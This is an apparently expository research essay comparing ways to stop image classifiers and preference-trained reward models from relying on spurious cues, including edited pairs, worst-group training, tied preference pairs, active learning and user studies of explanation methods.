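In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) trained image classifiers with a small set of edited pairs alongside the ordinary data. Programs and an image-editing model made the pairs, so the results don't involve human comparisons.

Each training iteration has two updates. The program first takes a batch of pairs and computes how much each feature contributes to each class's score in each version. It then adjusts the network to make these contributions more similar across the two versions. A network could do this by treating all images alike, so another term in the loss keeps images of different classes apart.

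The other update uses ordinary labelled images. Before making it, the program checks δ, the share of pairs whose two versions get different answers. If δ is at or above a threshold τ, the program rescales the ordinary update:

$$g_T=\alpha\,\|g_C\|\,\frac{\nabla L_T}{\|\nabla L_T\|},\qquad \alpha<1$$

Here g<sub>C</sub> is the gradient from the pairs and ∇L<sub>T</sub> is the gradient from the labels. The labels still set the direction of the ordinary update, but its size is only a fraction α of the correction's. A strong cue in the labelled data therefore can't outweigh the pairs. If δ is below τ, the ordinary update can be up to twice as large as the correction.

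The rescaling seems to be essential. When Surner and colleagues applied the two losses without it, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 10.2% on coloured digits and from 86.3% to 33.1% on birds. The threshold τ mattered less. It is zero in the listed settings for both tests, so the rescaling was always applied.

The table shows the main results. The figures for ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, are average accuracy on a test where the cue is reversed. All other figures are worst-group accuracy.

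| Data set | Pairs, as a share of the training set | Ordinary training | With pairs | Main competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 1,208 (3.2%) | 16.1% | 72.8% | Invariant risk minimization, 66.9% |
| Waterbirds-100 | 124 (2.6%) | 37.9% | 86.3% | GALS, 56.7% |
| CelebA | 1,208 (0.7%) | 47.8% | 74.7% | Group DRO, 88.9% |

ColoredMNIST has the same proportions as the earlier digit example, so a classifier that uses only shape can't be expected to beat 75%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.1%. The pairs therefore removed nearly all reliance on colour. Another method that relies on recoloured images matched the grey-digit result, so the advantage over invariant risk minimization probably comes more from the edits than from this training procedure. Surner and colleagues chose their settings on held-out digits with reversed colours, which a developer may not have.

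In Waterbirds-100, every training bird is on the matching background, as in the 1,000-photograph case without exceptions. The comparison doesn't include group DRO, which would have had no examples in two of the four groups. GALS uses a text description to direct the network's attention to the bird.

Surner's team also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and ignore the bird. Because bird and background always match in training, the labels divide the training images in the same way for both tasks. The pairs distinguished the tasks by keeping the bird and changing the background for one, and doing the opposite for the other. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% for birds and 86.7% for backgrounds. This directly shows that pairs can indicate which feature to use when the labels do not. The pairs weren't quite the only source of this information, though, because the team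 chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images that included the bird-background combinations missing from training.

On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender, group DRO did better by 14 points in the worst group and by two points on average (92.9% against 90.8%). Just Train Twice (JTT), which infers the exceptions from a first model's mistakes, also did better in the worst group (81.1%) but had a lower average. The team had told an image editor to change each person's gender while keeping their identity and hair colour. Gender and hairstyle are hard to separate in a photograph, so the edits changed more than the cue and left visible artefacts. Group DRO could learn from real photographs of blond men, but it needed group labels for more than a hundred times as many images as there were pairs.

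These comparisons are somewhat loose because Surner and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from the original papers. Their own CelebA result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

### Exact and generated edits

Alavi tested edits and group methods under the same conditions, with one optimizer and no early stopping. No people compared outputs here either. "Exact" edits reuse the operations that built the benchmark, such as pasting the same bird onto another background. "Generated" edits use language and vision models to search the classifier's mistakes for possible cues, then an image editor to try to change those cues. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits a network's last layer on balanced groups. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

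| Data set | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.2% | 78.9% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 87.6% | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
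| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 44.1% |

UrbanCars contains images of cars with two spurious cues, the background and another object in the scene. Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of dogs. Its one-to-one version pairs each breed with its own location, while its many-to-many version links several breeds with several locations.

Wherever exact edits were available, they beat all three group methods. Their lead over DFR is only 1.8 points on Waterbirds, and about one point against the 92.9% that DFR's developers reported. On the two data sets with two cues, the lead is more than seven points, which fits the arithmetic above, where two misleading cues very rarely occur together. In a further test with four cues added to pictures of cats and dogs, where the worst groups were nearly empty, edits reached 71.3% and the best group method 43.6%.

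Running the methods under the same conditions may have hurt some of the group methods. JTT, which relies on careful tuning, scored 49.8% on CelebA, far below the 81.1% in its own paper. Exact edits also had an advantage that real photographs seldom allow, because the program had the details of how the images were put together and could edit every one without error.

Generated edits did worse than the best group method on five of the six data sets. They rarely damaged the object, by Alavi's measurements, but often failed to change the cue. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed the automatic check switched the background. In one run on CelebA, an audit rejected the edit that changed gender and kept an edit for beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edit survived, so the procedure returned the ordinary model. Surner's team did much better on the same task by telling the editor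 which cue to change, but still did worse than group DRO.

The many-to-many dogs are the exception, where generated edits scored 46.5% and DFR 44.1%, though all the methods did badly. At present, labeling groups is the better choice for CelebA, and editing is better for composite images. A developer with ordinary photographs and plenty of exceptions to the spurious pattern has little reason to prefer generated edits unless group labels are unavailable.

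### Worst-group training on preference data

Preference data can have groups as well. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced DPO's average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\pi\max_g\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)$$

where 𝒟<sub>g</sub> is the set of comparisons from group g. As in group DRO, the algorithm raises a group's weight when its loss is high. It also corrects for group size, so that small groups don't lose influence just because the algorithm draws them less often.

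In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues grouped people by country, using answers to multiple-choice surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. A program took the most common answer in each country as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. With Gemma-2B, a small language model, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary training did. Both versions used a squared loss in place of DPO's logarithmic one. The researchers say the method offers little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

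One approach adds the group's name to each prompt, so the model can learn to answer the same question differently for Egypt and Japan. A developer who wants a model to ignore length would instead group the preference data by whether the longer or shorter reply won, and would have to leave that label out of the prompt.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the longer reply wins 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and each time it is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other reply. In the remaining 50, the winner is one unit shorter and 1.4 units more accurate. This could happen if judges slightly prefer long replies, so that a short one needs a bigger lead in accuracy to win. The tied replies are equally accurate and differ in length by three units. The table gives the weight on length that minimizes each loss, with the weight on accuracy fixed at 1.

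| Training | Shorter reply wins 50 of 1,000 | Shorter reply never wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.26 | Grows without limit |
| Worst-group DPO | 0.20 | Grows without limit |
| Ordinary DPO with 1,000 ties added | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times gives the same weight on length as worst-group DPO, 0.20. Both methods leave some weight on length because they balance the losses of the two groups rather than the scores of equally good replies. Long winners have a smaller lead in accuracy, and a small reward for length makes up the difference. Ties also leave some weight on length, but they work almost as well without any exceptions in the data. Counting each tie more heavily would reduce the weight further. Srivastava and colleagues' loss has a setting for this, which they left at 1.

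The two approaches in the table take different amounts of effort. A program can count words and assign all 1,000 comparisons to groups automatically, while somebody has to produce the ties. For a cue such as a flattering tone, the groups would need labels too.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses worst-group training with a cue's values as the groups. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) comes closest in form. It used a clustering program to sort comparisons into six groups by the content of prompts and replies, and reward functions to supply the preferences. When the mix of groups changed at test time, worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% for one small model and left it at 83.4% for another. Clusters of similar texts may not separate the comparisons where a cue helps from those where it misleads, so the small effect is weak evidence about how the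 method would handle cues such as length or tone.

In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 359 pairs of answers about European financial regulation that language models had judged. The method scored 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.09 for plain DPO. A different kind of reweighting may be more promising for cues. Patterning, a 2026 method described by Moya and colleagues, reweights individual preference pairs according to their estimated effect on a reward model's behavior, so it doesn't need groups.

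### Human comparisons in a new setting

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then asked the models to summarize news articles. They used GPT-5-nano, a language model, to judge how often the models' summaries were better than reference summaries.

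A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, won 59.6% of the time on Reddit and 36.1% on news. DPO on the human comparisons raised these figures to 89.9% and 58.1%. Much of what the model learned from the comparisons evidently carried over to news, but the gap between the two settings grew from 23.5 to 31.8 points. The study doesn't isolate a cue, so the gap may come partly from habits that suit Reddit and partly from news being harder to summarize.

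The size of the gap can mislead, too. A reinforcement-learning method in the same study had a gap of only 3.8 points, but it won 58.8% on news, hardly more than DPO. Its gap was small mainly because it did much worse on Reddit. (This method is group relative policy optimization, which shares the abbreviation GRPO with Ramesh's method but is otherwise unrelated to it.)

Karouzos and colleagues also tried adding preference pairs from the new setting, news. They always marked a larger model's summary as the winner and the original reference as the loser. Training on these pairs in both stages raised the win rate on news to 78.5%. Similar pairs for Reddit posts gave only 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from matching the setting rather than from the larger model's general quality.

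However, these pairs had a flaw, which the 1,000-photograph case illustrates. The larger model's style predicted the winner every time, so the trained model learned that style along with whatever made the summaries good. About 10% of its summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those from the model trained on Reddit comparisons. Its summaries of any one article also became much less varied in meaning, and neither problem showed up in the judge's win rates. Targeted preferences can therefore correct one weakness while teaching a new cue. Ties between a plain summary and an equally good one in the larger model's style might have prevented this, but the study didn't test them.

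Unlabelled examples from the new setting may be enough in simple cases. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used a computer-generated task of picking the odd one out of five foods. In the training preferences, the odd one was always outside a single category, such as fruit, so a reward model could succeed by rejecting fruit. A model trained only on those preferences often did no better than chance on new categories, while one that also received unlabelled examples from the new categories learned the intended rule. Those examples provided data from a second environment without including any judgement about what to ignore.

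### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to compare training on human preferences with group DRO on the same task with equal annotation effort. The nearest is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compared CFKD with group DRO and DFR but used a trained network as CFKD's teacher. A version with a human teacher would be easy to set up. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) lists a human as one possible teacher. Researchers could time that person's verdicts on the edited images and give group DRO the same number of hours of background labelling.

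A test for chatbots would take more work. The cue should be one that a program can't simply count, such as a confident tone, and the questions should have known answers. Researchers could start with human comparisons in which the more confident reply usually wins and then spend equal hours of annotators' time in three ways:

- Annotators make more comparisons of the same kind, which shows what extra effort achieves without any targeting.
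- Annotators mark which reply in each existing pair sounds more confident. Worst-group DPO then uses these marks as groups but leaves them out of the prompt.
- Annotators judge new pairs that state the same facts in different tones, and they may call a tie. Nobody tells them what the pairs are for.

Every label would have to count toward the budget, including those on the validation set, because JTT and Invariance Pair Guidance both use validation groups to choose their settings. Another model should train on the new pairs with winners chosen at random instead of by annotators. If it did as well as the model trained on the annotators' choices, the benefit would come from the design of the pairs and not from human judgement.

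The share of comparisons in which the less confident reply wins should vary, perhaps from 5% down to none. Group labels will probably work well near 5%, especially if editors find it hard to change a reply's tone without changing its content. Ties will probably work better than group labels as the share approaches zero.

The main test would use pairs of replies in which the more confident one is wrong. Researchers should also measure how much a model's score changes when the same reply is written in a different tone, since worst-group accuracy can miss a small remaining weight on tone. Checking the facts against known answers would be better than asking language models to judge the replies. In the study of financial regulation, such judges gave their highest marks to a model that cited about three times as many sources as the others, even though its citations were the least accurate.

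## How much targeted feedback is needed?

The number of ties a model needs depends partly on how many cues it could use. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to a reply's score for each unit of length and 0.2 for each unit of confident tone, and a developer wants both weights to be zero. Training on a tie shrinks the gap between the two replies' scores, so what the model learns depends on how the replies differ.

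| How the first reply differs from the second | Gap in score | What an exact tie requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit longer | 0.3 | The weight on length is zero |
| 1 unit longer and 1 unit less confident | 0.1 | The two weights are equal |
| 2 units longer and 3 units less confident | 0 | The weight on length is 1.5 times the weight on tone |

No single tie in the table forces both weights to zero, but any two do. In general, a linear model with k cues needs k ties whose differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A thousand ties between responses that differ only in length would not stop the model from rewarding a confident tone.

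Fewer ties can be enough if they differ in exactly the right direction. The training comparisons pull the cue weights in one overall direction, and a tie that differs in exactly that direction can block the pull. If length and tone vary equally and independently in the example, a single tie that differs by three units of length and two of tone would bring both weights to zero. But the right direction depends on the training data, so the same tie might not work after the developer adds new comparisons, whereas ties that span all the cues work whichever way the comparisons pull the weights.

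The amount of targeted feedback needed depends on how many ways the cues can vary independently, which may be smaller than the number of cues someone could name. If one hospital's scanner always makes images brighter, grainier and slightly rotated, those three changes form a single direction in a linear model. Scanning one patient on that machine and on another hospital's could then reveal all three changes, even if nobody had noticed the rotation.

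### Imperfect pairs

*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the spanning argument and extends it to faulty pairs. Its method, noisy counterfactual matching, takes pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction and constrains a linear model to ignore how the two inputs in each pair differ. With perfect pairs, the method needs only as many independent pairs as there are spurious dimensions.

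Errors in the pairs cause a problem even when there are many pairs. A hundred pairs with small random errors differ in up to a hundred directions, and a model that ignored all of them would lose core features too. The method therefore makes the model ignore only the r directions in which the pairs differ most. If r is too small, some spurious cues remain, and if it is too large, the model loses useful information.

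When r is large enough to cover all the cues, their bound for logistic regression simplifies to

$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\frac{2\,\|\theta\|\,\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\|\varepsilon\|}{\sigma_s}$$

Here ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights, λ₁ measures how far the cues shift in the new setting, and ‖ε‖ is the size of the errors in the pairs. The denominator, σ<sub>s</sub>, measures how strongly the pairs cover the cue direction they cover least.

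σ<sub>s</sub> is small when the tied pairs differ in nearly the same way. If one pair differs only by a unit of length and another only by a unit of tone, σ<sub>s</sub> is 1. If both differ by a unit of length and the second also differs by 0.1 units of tone, they still span both cues, but σ<sub>s</sub> falls to 0.07. The same errors then contribute about 14 times as much to the bound. A developer can compensate with more pairs, but would need fewer if the pairs were more varied.

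Bai and colleagues tested how many pairs are needed, using artificial data in which 20 of 100 variables were spurious. Twenty exact pairs were enough to match a model trained directly on the test conditions. Slightly noisy pairs worked equally well, but accuracy fell when the noise was five or ten times as large.

In one Waterbirds experiment, only a final linear layer was trained on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model, using 240 pairs that matched birds on unusual backgrounds with birds on usual ones. Worst-group accuracy was 81.2%, only about three points above the 78.1% from ordinary training. When images were paired at random instead, it dropped to 26.9%. Random pairs often differ in the bird as well as the background, so the model learned to ignore both. No people judged pairs in these experiments.

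### Choosing ties by the model's own mistakes

A neural network usually needs far more ties than the linear minimum. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ones are worth including. They start from the effect of a single tie on a linear model's cue weights. If the two replies differ by d in their cues and the model's scores for them differ by m, the gradient of the tie's loss is

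$$g=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

Training moves the weights opposite to g, so the tie changes them only along d. The gap m determines the size of the change.

If the gap m is zero, the push is zero, because the tie's loss is already at its minimum. The gap can be zero because the model ignores the cues or because the effects of two cues cancel. The third tie in the first table has a gap of zero although the model rewards both length and confidence. Training on that tie would not change the model until another tie had changed one of the weights.

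A push along d doesn't always reduce reliance on the cues, because training also readjusts the other weights. To predict the full effect, the team calculates each tie's influence from the strength of the push and the curvature of the training loss. The curvature measures how sharply the loss on the ordinary comparisons rises when the weights move in each direction. In a test with ten core features and ten cues, the predicted and actual effects of single ties had the same sign 99.8% of the time. Some ties increased reliance on the cues, as predicted.

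Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation, so the paper also offers a shortcut. The developer trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, uses it to score both replies in every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gap, m, between the two scores. If the ties' differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as the variation in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2).

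| Gap in score, m | Strength of push, as a share of the maximum | Expected influence, compared with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 8.3 |

As the gap between the two replies grows, the push levels off, but the expected influence keeps growing. This is because a very large gap suggests that the replies differ in exactly the combination of cues the model uses most.

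### Three hundred ties beside five thousand comparisons

The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small language model from the team's earlier hotel experiment. In a new version of that task, seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size and floor number, usually improved along with a hotel's true value. A program made each tie by copying all seven details from another hotel into the winner's description.

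In the other task, the model had to prefer a safe reply to an unsafe one. A program added blue diamond emojis to both replies, and the safe one nearly always got more. Each tie paired a safe reply with the same text without the diamonds.

Each task had 5,000 strict comparisons and a pool of 2,000 possible ties. The team retrained the model from its original state on the strict comparisons plus some of the ties. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

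| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, cues reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, cues unrelated to value | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, cue reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, cue unrelated to safety | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without any ties, accuracy on hotels with reversed cues was 30.5%. Beating 750 random ties took 300 selected ties on that test and 500 on the emoji task. These are 6% and 10% of the number of strict comparisons, so a fairly small addition can counteract a cue that thousands of comparisons reward.

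The emoji task is harder to explain by geometry. It has only one cue, so a linear model would need only one exact tie. But accuracy with the cue reversed was still rising between 500 and 2,000 ties. Part of the reason is that the ties compete with the strict comparisons. A network may also have to learn separately that diamonds don't matter in refusals, in recipes and in legal advice.

The number of ties needed also depends on the model. Moya and colleagues repeated the hotel task once with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another developer. With 500 random ties, it scored 27.2% on reversed cues, compared with 74.6% for Llama. Selecting the 500 ties by their gaps raised Qwen's score to 62.6%, slightly above the 62.0% it reached with 1,000 random ties. Even the full pool raised it to only about 82%. A developer who chose the number of ties from the Llama results would have used far too few for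 Qwen.

Selecting ties reduces training time, but not necessarily human work. The program had already made all 2,000 ties, and each pair was known to be equally good. If people had to check every candidate first, choosing 300 afterwards would save no judging. It would be better to let a program make unchecked candidates, rank them by their gaps, and ask people to judge only the top 300.

However, a large gap can also mean that the model has correctly rated the better reply higher. Ranking by gap would then put many false ties near the top of the list, and people would reject a larger share of the candidates than in a random sample. *Selective Tie Learning* doesn't test this, since its ties were equal, or nearly equal, by construction.

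### Can too few examples make things worse?

An older experiment gives a reason to worry about using very small amounts of targeted feedback. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained small recurrent networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. In one version, the right answer was "yes" if the first number equalled the last. The spurious cue was the presence of a 2 anywhere in the sequence. Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both features and the other half had neither, so either feature alone predicted the answer.

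A program then added sequences that had the core feature but not the cue. With up to about 2,000 of them, or 1% of the training data, the networks got better at such sequences but no better, and sometimes worse, at sequences with neither feature. Apparently they had started to answer "yes" more often whenever there was no 2, a new rule that still used the cue and ignored the first and last numbers. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence only when the program added more examples, as it should if a network is using the core feature.

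A developer who tested only on new examples of the kind just added would have missed this harm, because the new rule gets those examples right and the harm appears on ordinary inputs.

The type of example also mattered. Sequences with the cue but not the core feature taught the networks to stop relying on the cue, but on average had no detectable effect on whether the networks recognized the core feature by itself. Unfortunately, such sequences are often easier to produce than ones with the core feature but not the cue. Jha and colleagues mention the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models rely on shared words. A template can produce many pairs that share words but don't follow from each other ("man bites dog", "dog bites man"), while a pair in which one sentence follows from the other without sharing its words probably needs a human writer.

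Adding counterexamples had no effect when the core feature almost never appeared without the cue. Ties and edited pairs should be less vulnerable to this problem, because removing the diamonds from a safe reply creates the missing combination, the core feature without the cue. But a tie doesn't show that the reply is good, so the model still has to learn what makes a reply safe from the strict comparisons.

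These networks were tiny by current standards and had no pretraining, so the 1% threshold may not apply to a modern language model. Recent experiments have barely tested that threshold. *Selective Tie Learning* tested language models with as few as 100 ties, or 2% of the number of strict comparisons. On the hotel data, this raised accuracy on reversed cues from 30.5% to 55.9%. Surner and colleagues improved an image classifier with edited pairs that amounted to only 0.7% of its training set, but they deliberately gave the pairs more influence than the ordinary data.

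One result from the hotel task resembles the older warning. Moya and colleagues also tried adding ties to a model already trained on the strict comparisons, instead of retraining from the start. With 100 ties, this gave better accuracy on reversed cues than retraining did (67.3% against 55.9%). But at every number of ties tested, the model's scores for equally good hotels were further apart than before it was trained on ties. With all 2,000 ties, the average squared gap was 32.75, compared with 27.38 before the ties and 0.48 after retraining from the start.

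The extra training may have enlarged all the model's score gaps, including the ones that reflect true value. This would explain why accuracy could improve even as the response to the cues grew. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and the score gaps on held-out ties.

### Asking for labels instead

People can also supply ordinary class labels, which take less thought than judging whether two replies are equally good. In active learning, a model selects the unlabelled examples whose labels are expected to be most useful. If a bird classifier hasn't learned whether to rely on the bird or the background, it should be least confident about photographs where they suggest different labels. Labelling one of those photographs "waterbird" helps teach the classifier which to use, without the labeller having to mention backgrounds.

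*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared active learning with labelling random examples. To bring a pretrained model to the same accuracy, random labelling needed five times as many labels on Waterbirds, 1.8 times as many for photographs from wildlife cameras, 1.6 times as many for detecting people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1.3 times as many for Amazon reviews. The labels came from the existing datasets, so the experiments assume a labeller who agrees with them.

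The savings disappeared when the network had no pretraining. Tamkin and colleagues found that birds and backgrounds were much easier to separate in the pretrained network's features, which may be why the network was more uncertain about images where the two conflicted. Pretraining on everyday photographs didn't help with tumour tissue or satellite images, where active learning did no better than random choice and sometimes worse. The method also can only select examples that are already in the pool.

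Correcting a model with a few new labels is harder when the existing dataset is large. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100. Each new batch makes up only about 2% of the training data, so it has little effect on the average loss, and a large network can memorize it.

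Their method, CAML, keeps the new examples separate from the older data. At each step, it simulates a small update on the older data, then measures the loss on the new batch after that update. Training on this loss favors networks that get better at the new examples by learning from the old ones. Later batches build on the earlier ones in the same way.

The next table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds images in which the bird and background don't match. Every entry uses the same number of labels. BADGE selects varied examples that are likely to change the network a lot.

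| How the 500 examples were chosen | Simply added to the training set | CAML |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Least confident | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| BADGE | 39.1% | 69.0% |

With the same 5,000 labels, accuracy ranged from 39% to 69%. Exceptions made up 54.4% of the examples chosen by the selection rule that was best at finding them (about 272 of 500), compared with 3.6% (18) for random choice. But on CivilComments, the set of online comments, accuracy was between 39% and 41% for all four selection rules when Chew and Wang simply added the examples to the training set. With CAML, the best result was 63.1%.

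### Twenty labels, with some help

Retraining only a network's last layer can take even fewer new labels. In selective last-layer finetuning, LaBonte and colleagues compare a fully trained network with a version saved early in training. They request labels for the held-out examples on which the two disagree most, then finetune the last layer on those examples. They needed less than 3% of the held-out class labels, and in some cases only 20 labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with their own version of deep feature reweighting (DFR) for comparison.

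| Held-out labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with the most disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Class and group labels (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The random examples did surprisingly well. On Waterbirds, this is because about half the held-out images are exceptions. The training procedure also balanced the classes, which helps a lot on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is much rarer than the other.

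Adding exceptions helps most when there are few of them. In a separate test, the team varied the number of worst-group examples in the retraining set while keeping its total size fixed. On average over the four datasets, the first quarter of those examples brought 67% of the total improvement over ordinary training. On CelebA, that quarter was 23 blond men in a set of 368 photographs. Part of this gain also comes from class balancing.

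The figure of 20 labels excludes much other human work. The network had already learned its features from a fully labelled training set, and the team chose the settings using a separate validation set with group labels. They report that the method still works with 1% of those group labels, but someone must still know what the groups are.

### How much work is a judgement?

Twenty class labels, 240 matched pairs and 300 ties are hard to compare by count because each kind of feedback can take a different amount of time to collect. Suppose it takes someone five seconds to name a bird and three minutes to check that two long replies are equally good. Then 500 labels take about 42 minutes, 300 ties take 15 hours, and checking a pool of 2,000 possible ties takes 100 hours. These times are assumptions, but they show how a method that needs fewer judgements can take more time. Making the pairs may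 take even longer if a person has to edit them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) comes closer to measuring human effort, using a robot experiment with preferences from real people. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected something. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close the arm gets to a person. The robot then shows two possible movements at a time, and a person picks the better one.

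The method represents what the person wants as a weighted sum of features. Before asking anything, it keeps its estimates for the well-demonstrated features, assumes that irrelevant ones (such as the distance to an apple) have weights near zero, and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. It then chooses the questions expected to be most informative, which are mainly about the neglected features. It can also add an explanation that names the feature to focus on.

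The user study had 12 participants, each of whom tried all four combinations of targeted or ordinary questions, with or without an explanation. For each combination, they answered ten questions about a robot that had not accounted for its distance from a laptop and ten about one that had not accounted for its distance from a person. That makes 80 answers per participant and 960 in all.

After ten answers, both targeting and explanations had significantly improved the robot's choice of movements (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, both p < 0.001). Each helped more when combined with the other (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). The effects were large and consistent for such a small group. In simulations with artificial answers, targeting improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

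Ten answers can be enough here because the robot has little left to learn. If only one weight is unknown, ten well-chosen questions with error-free answers could in principle narrow its possible range to about a thousandth of the original. A language model has no short list of features with one weight each, so the number doesn't apply to chatbots.

More answers of the same kind didn't always help. In the simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. The simulated people looked only at the named feature, so their answers showed that it mattered but not how much compared with everything else, and so the robot gradually gave it too much weight. One participant was similarly unsure "how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors".

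Explanations made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload ratings on a standard questionnaire. Targeting by itself had no effect on workload. Merker and colleagues also compared these ratings with those of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not statistically significant.

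The researchers told the participants the four goals of the task at the start, and gave the robot a correct list of the features that its teacher had neglected. The figure of ten answers per task therefore doesn't include the effort of discovering what the robot had got wrong. For a chatbot with an unknown fault, that effort could be most of the work.

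## Do people notice the cues a model relies on?

A developer would only ask for ties between short and long replies if they already suspected that the model rewards length. In most of the experiments so far, nobody had to find the cue, because the researchers had planted it or chosen one that was well known from earlier work. Two user studies of image classifiers give some idea of how people do when they have to look for the cue, although the participants rated models or described errors and did not compare outputs.

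### Explanations with and without a warning

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a planted cue. To plant the cue, the team added a mark, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the mark if adding it to other images changed the classifier's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if the prediction changed for fewer than 10%.

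The team randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious cues. Participants also saw one of the following:

- A heat map (SmoothGrad) shows which pixels most affect the prediction.
- Concept scores (TCAV) show how much the prediction depends on features that someone has named, such as floppy ears.
- Influential examples are the training images that most affected the prediction.
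- The control condition showed only the predictions.

A useful explanation should lower people's ratings of a classifier that relies on a spurious cue without lowering their ratings of a sound one. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Relies on cue, no warning | Sound, warning | Relies on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
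| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median fell below the midpoint of 3. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier. A warning without any explanation didn't help, since those participants rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one.

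Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three explanations is effective when the user doesn't know the cue, though their medians look slightly better than that. Even without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty classifier's median rating by a point and left the sound one's at 4, so some participants evidently sensed that something was wrong. But a vague doubt isn't enough for targeted feedback, because people can't write a tie about a cue they haven't identified.

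These explanations leave the user to do most of the work of finding a cue, which helps account for the results. A heat map can reveal a tag only if the user looks at an image that has one and asks about the class the tag predicts. Concept scores cover only the concepts someone thought to test. Influential examples help if the user starts from a tagged image and then notices that the training images have tags too.

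Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps directly with ideal ones that highlighted only the cue, using pictures of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. A similarity score of 1 meant the two images were identical. The average score was between 0.47 and 0.88 for classifiers that relied on a tag, depending on the task and the type of heat map, but only between 0.13 and 0.35 for classifiers that relied on a blurred background. Even someone looking for the blur would have had trouble seeing it in these heat maps.

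Heat maps also produced false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, the simplest type highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it, scoring 0.71 for classifiers that did and 0.76 for classifiers that ignored it.

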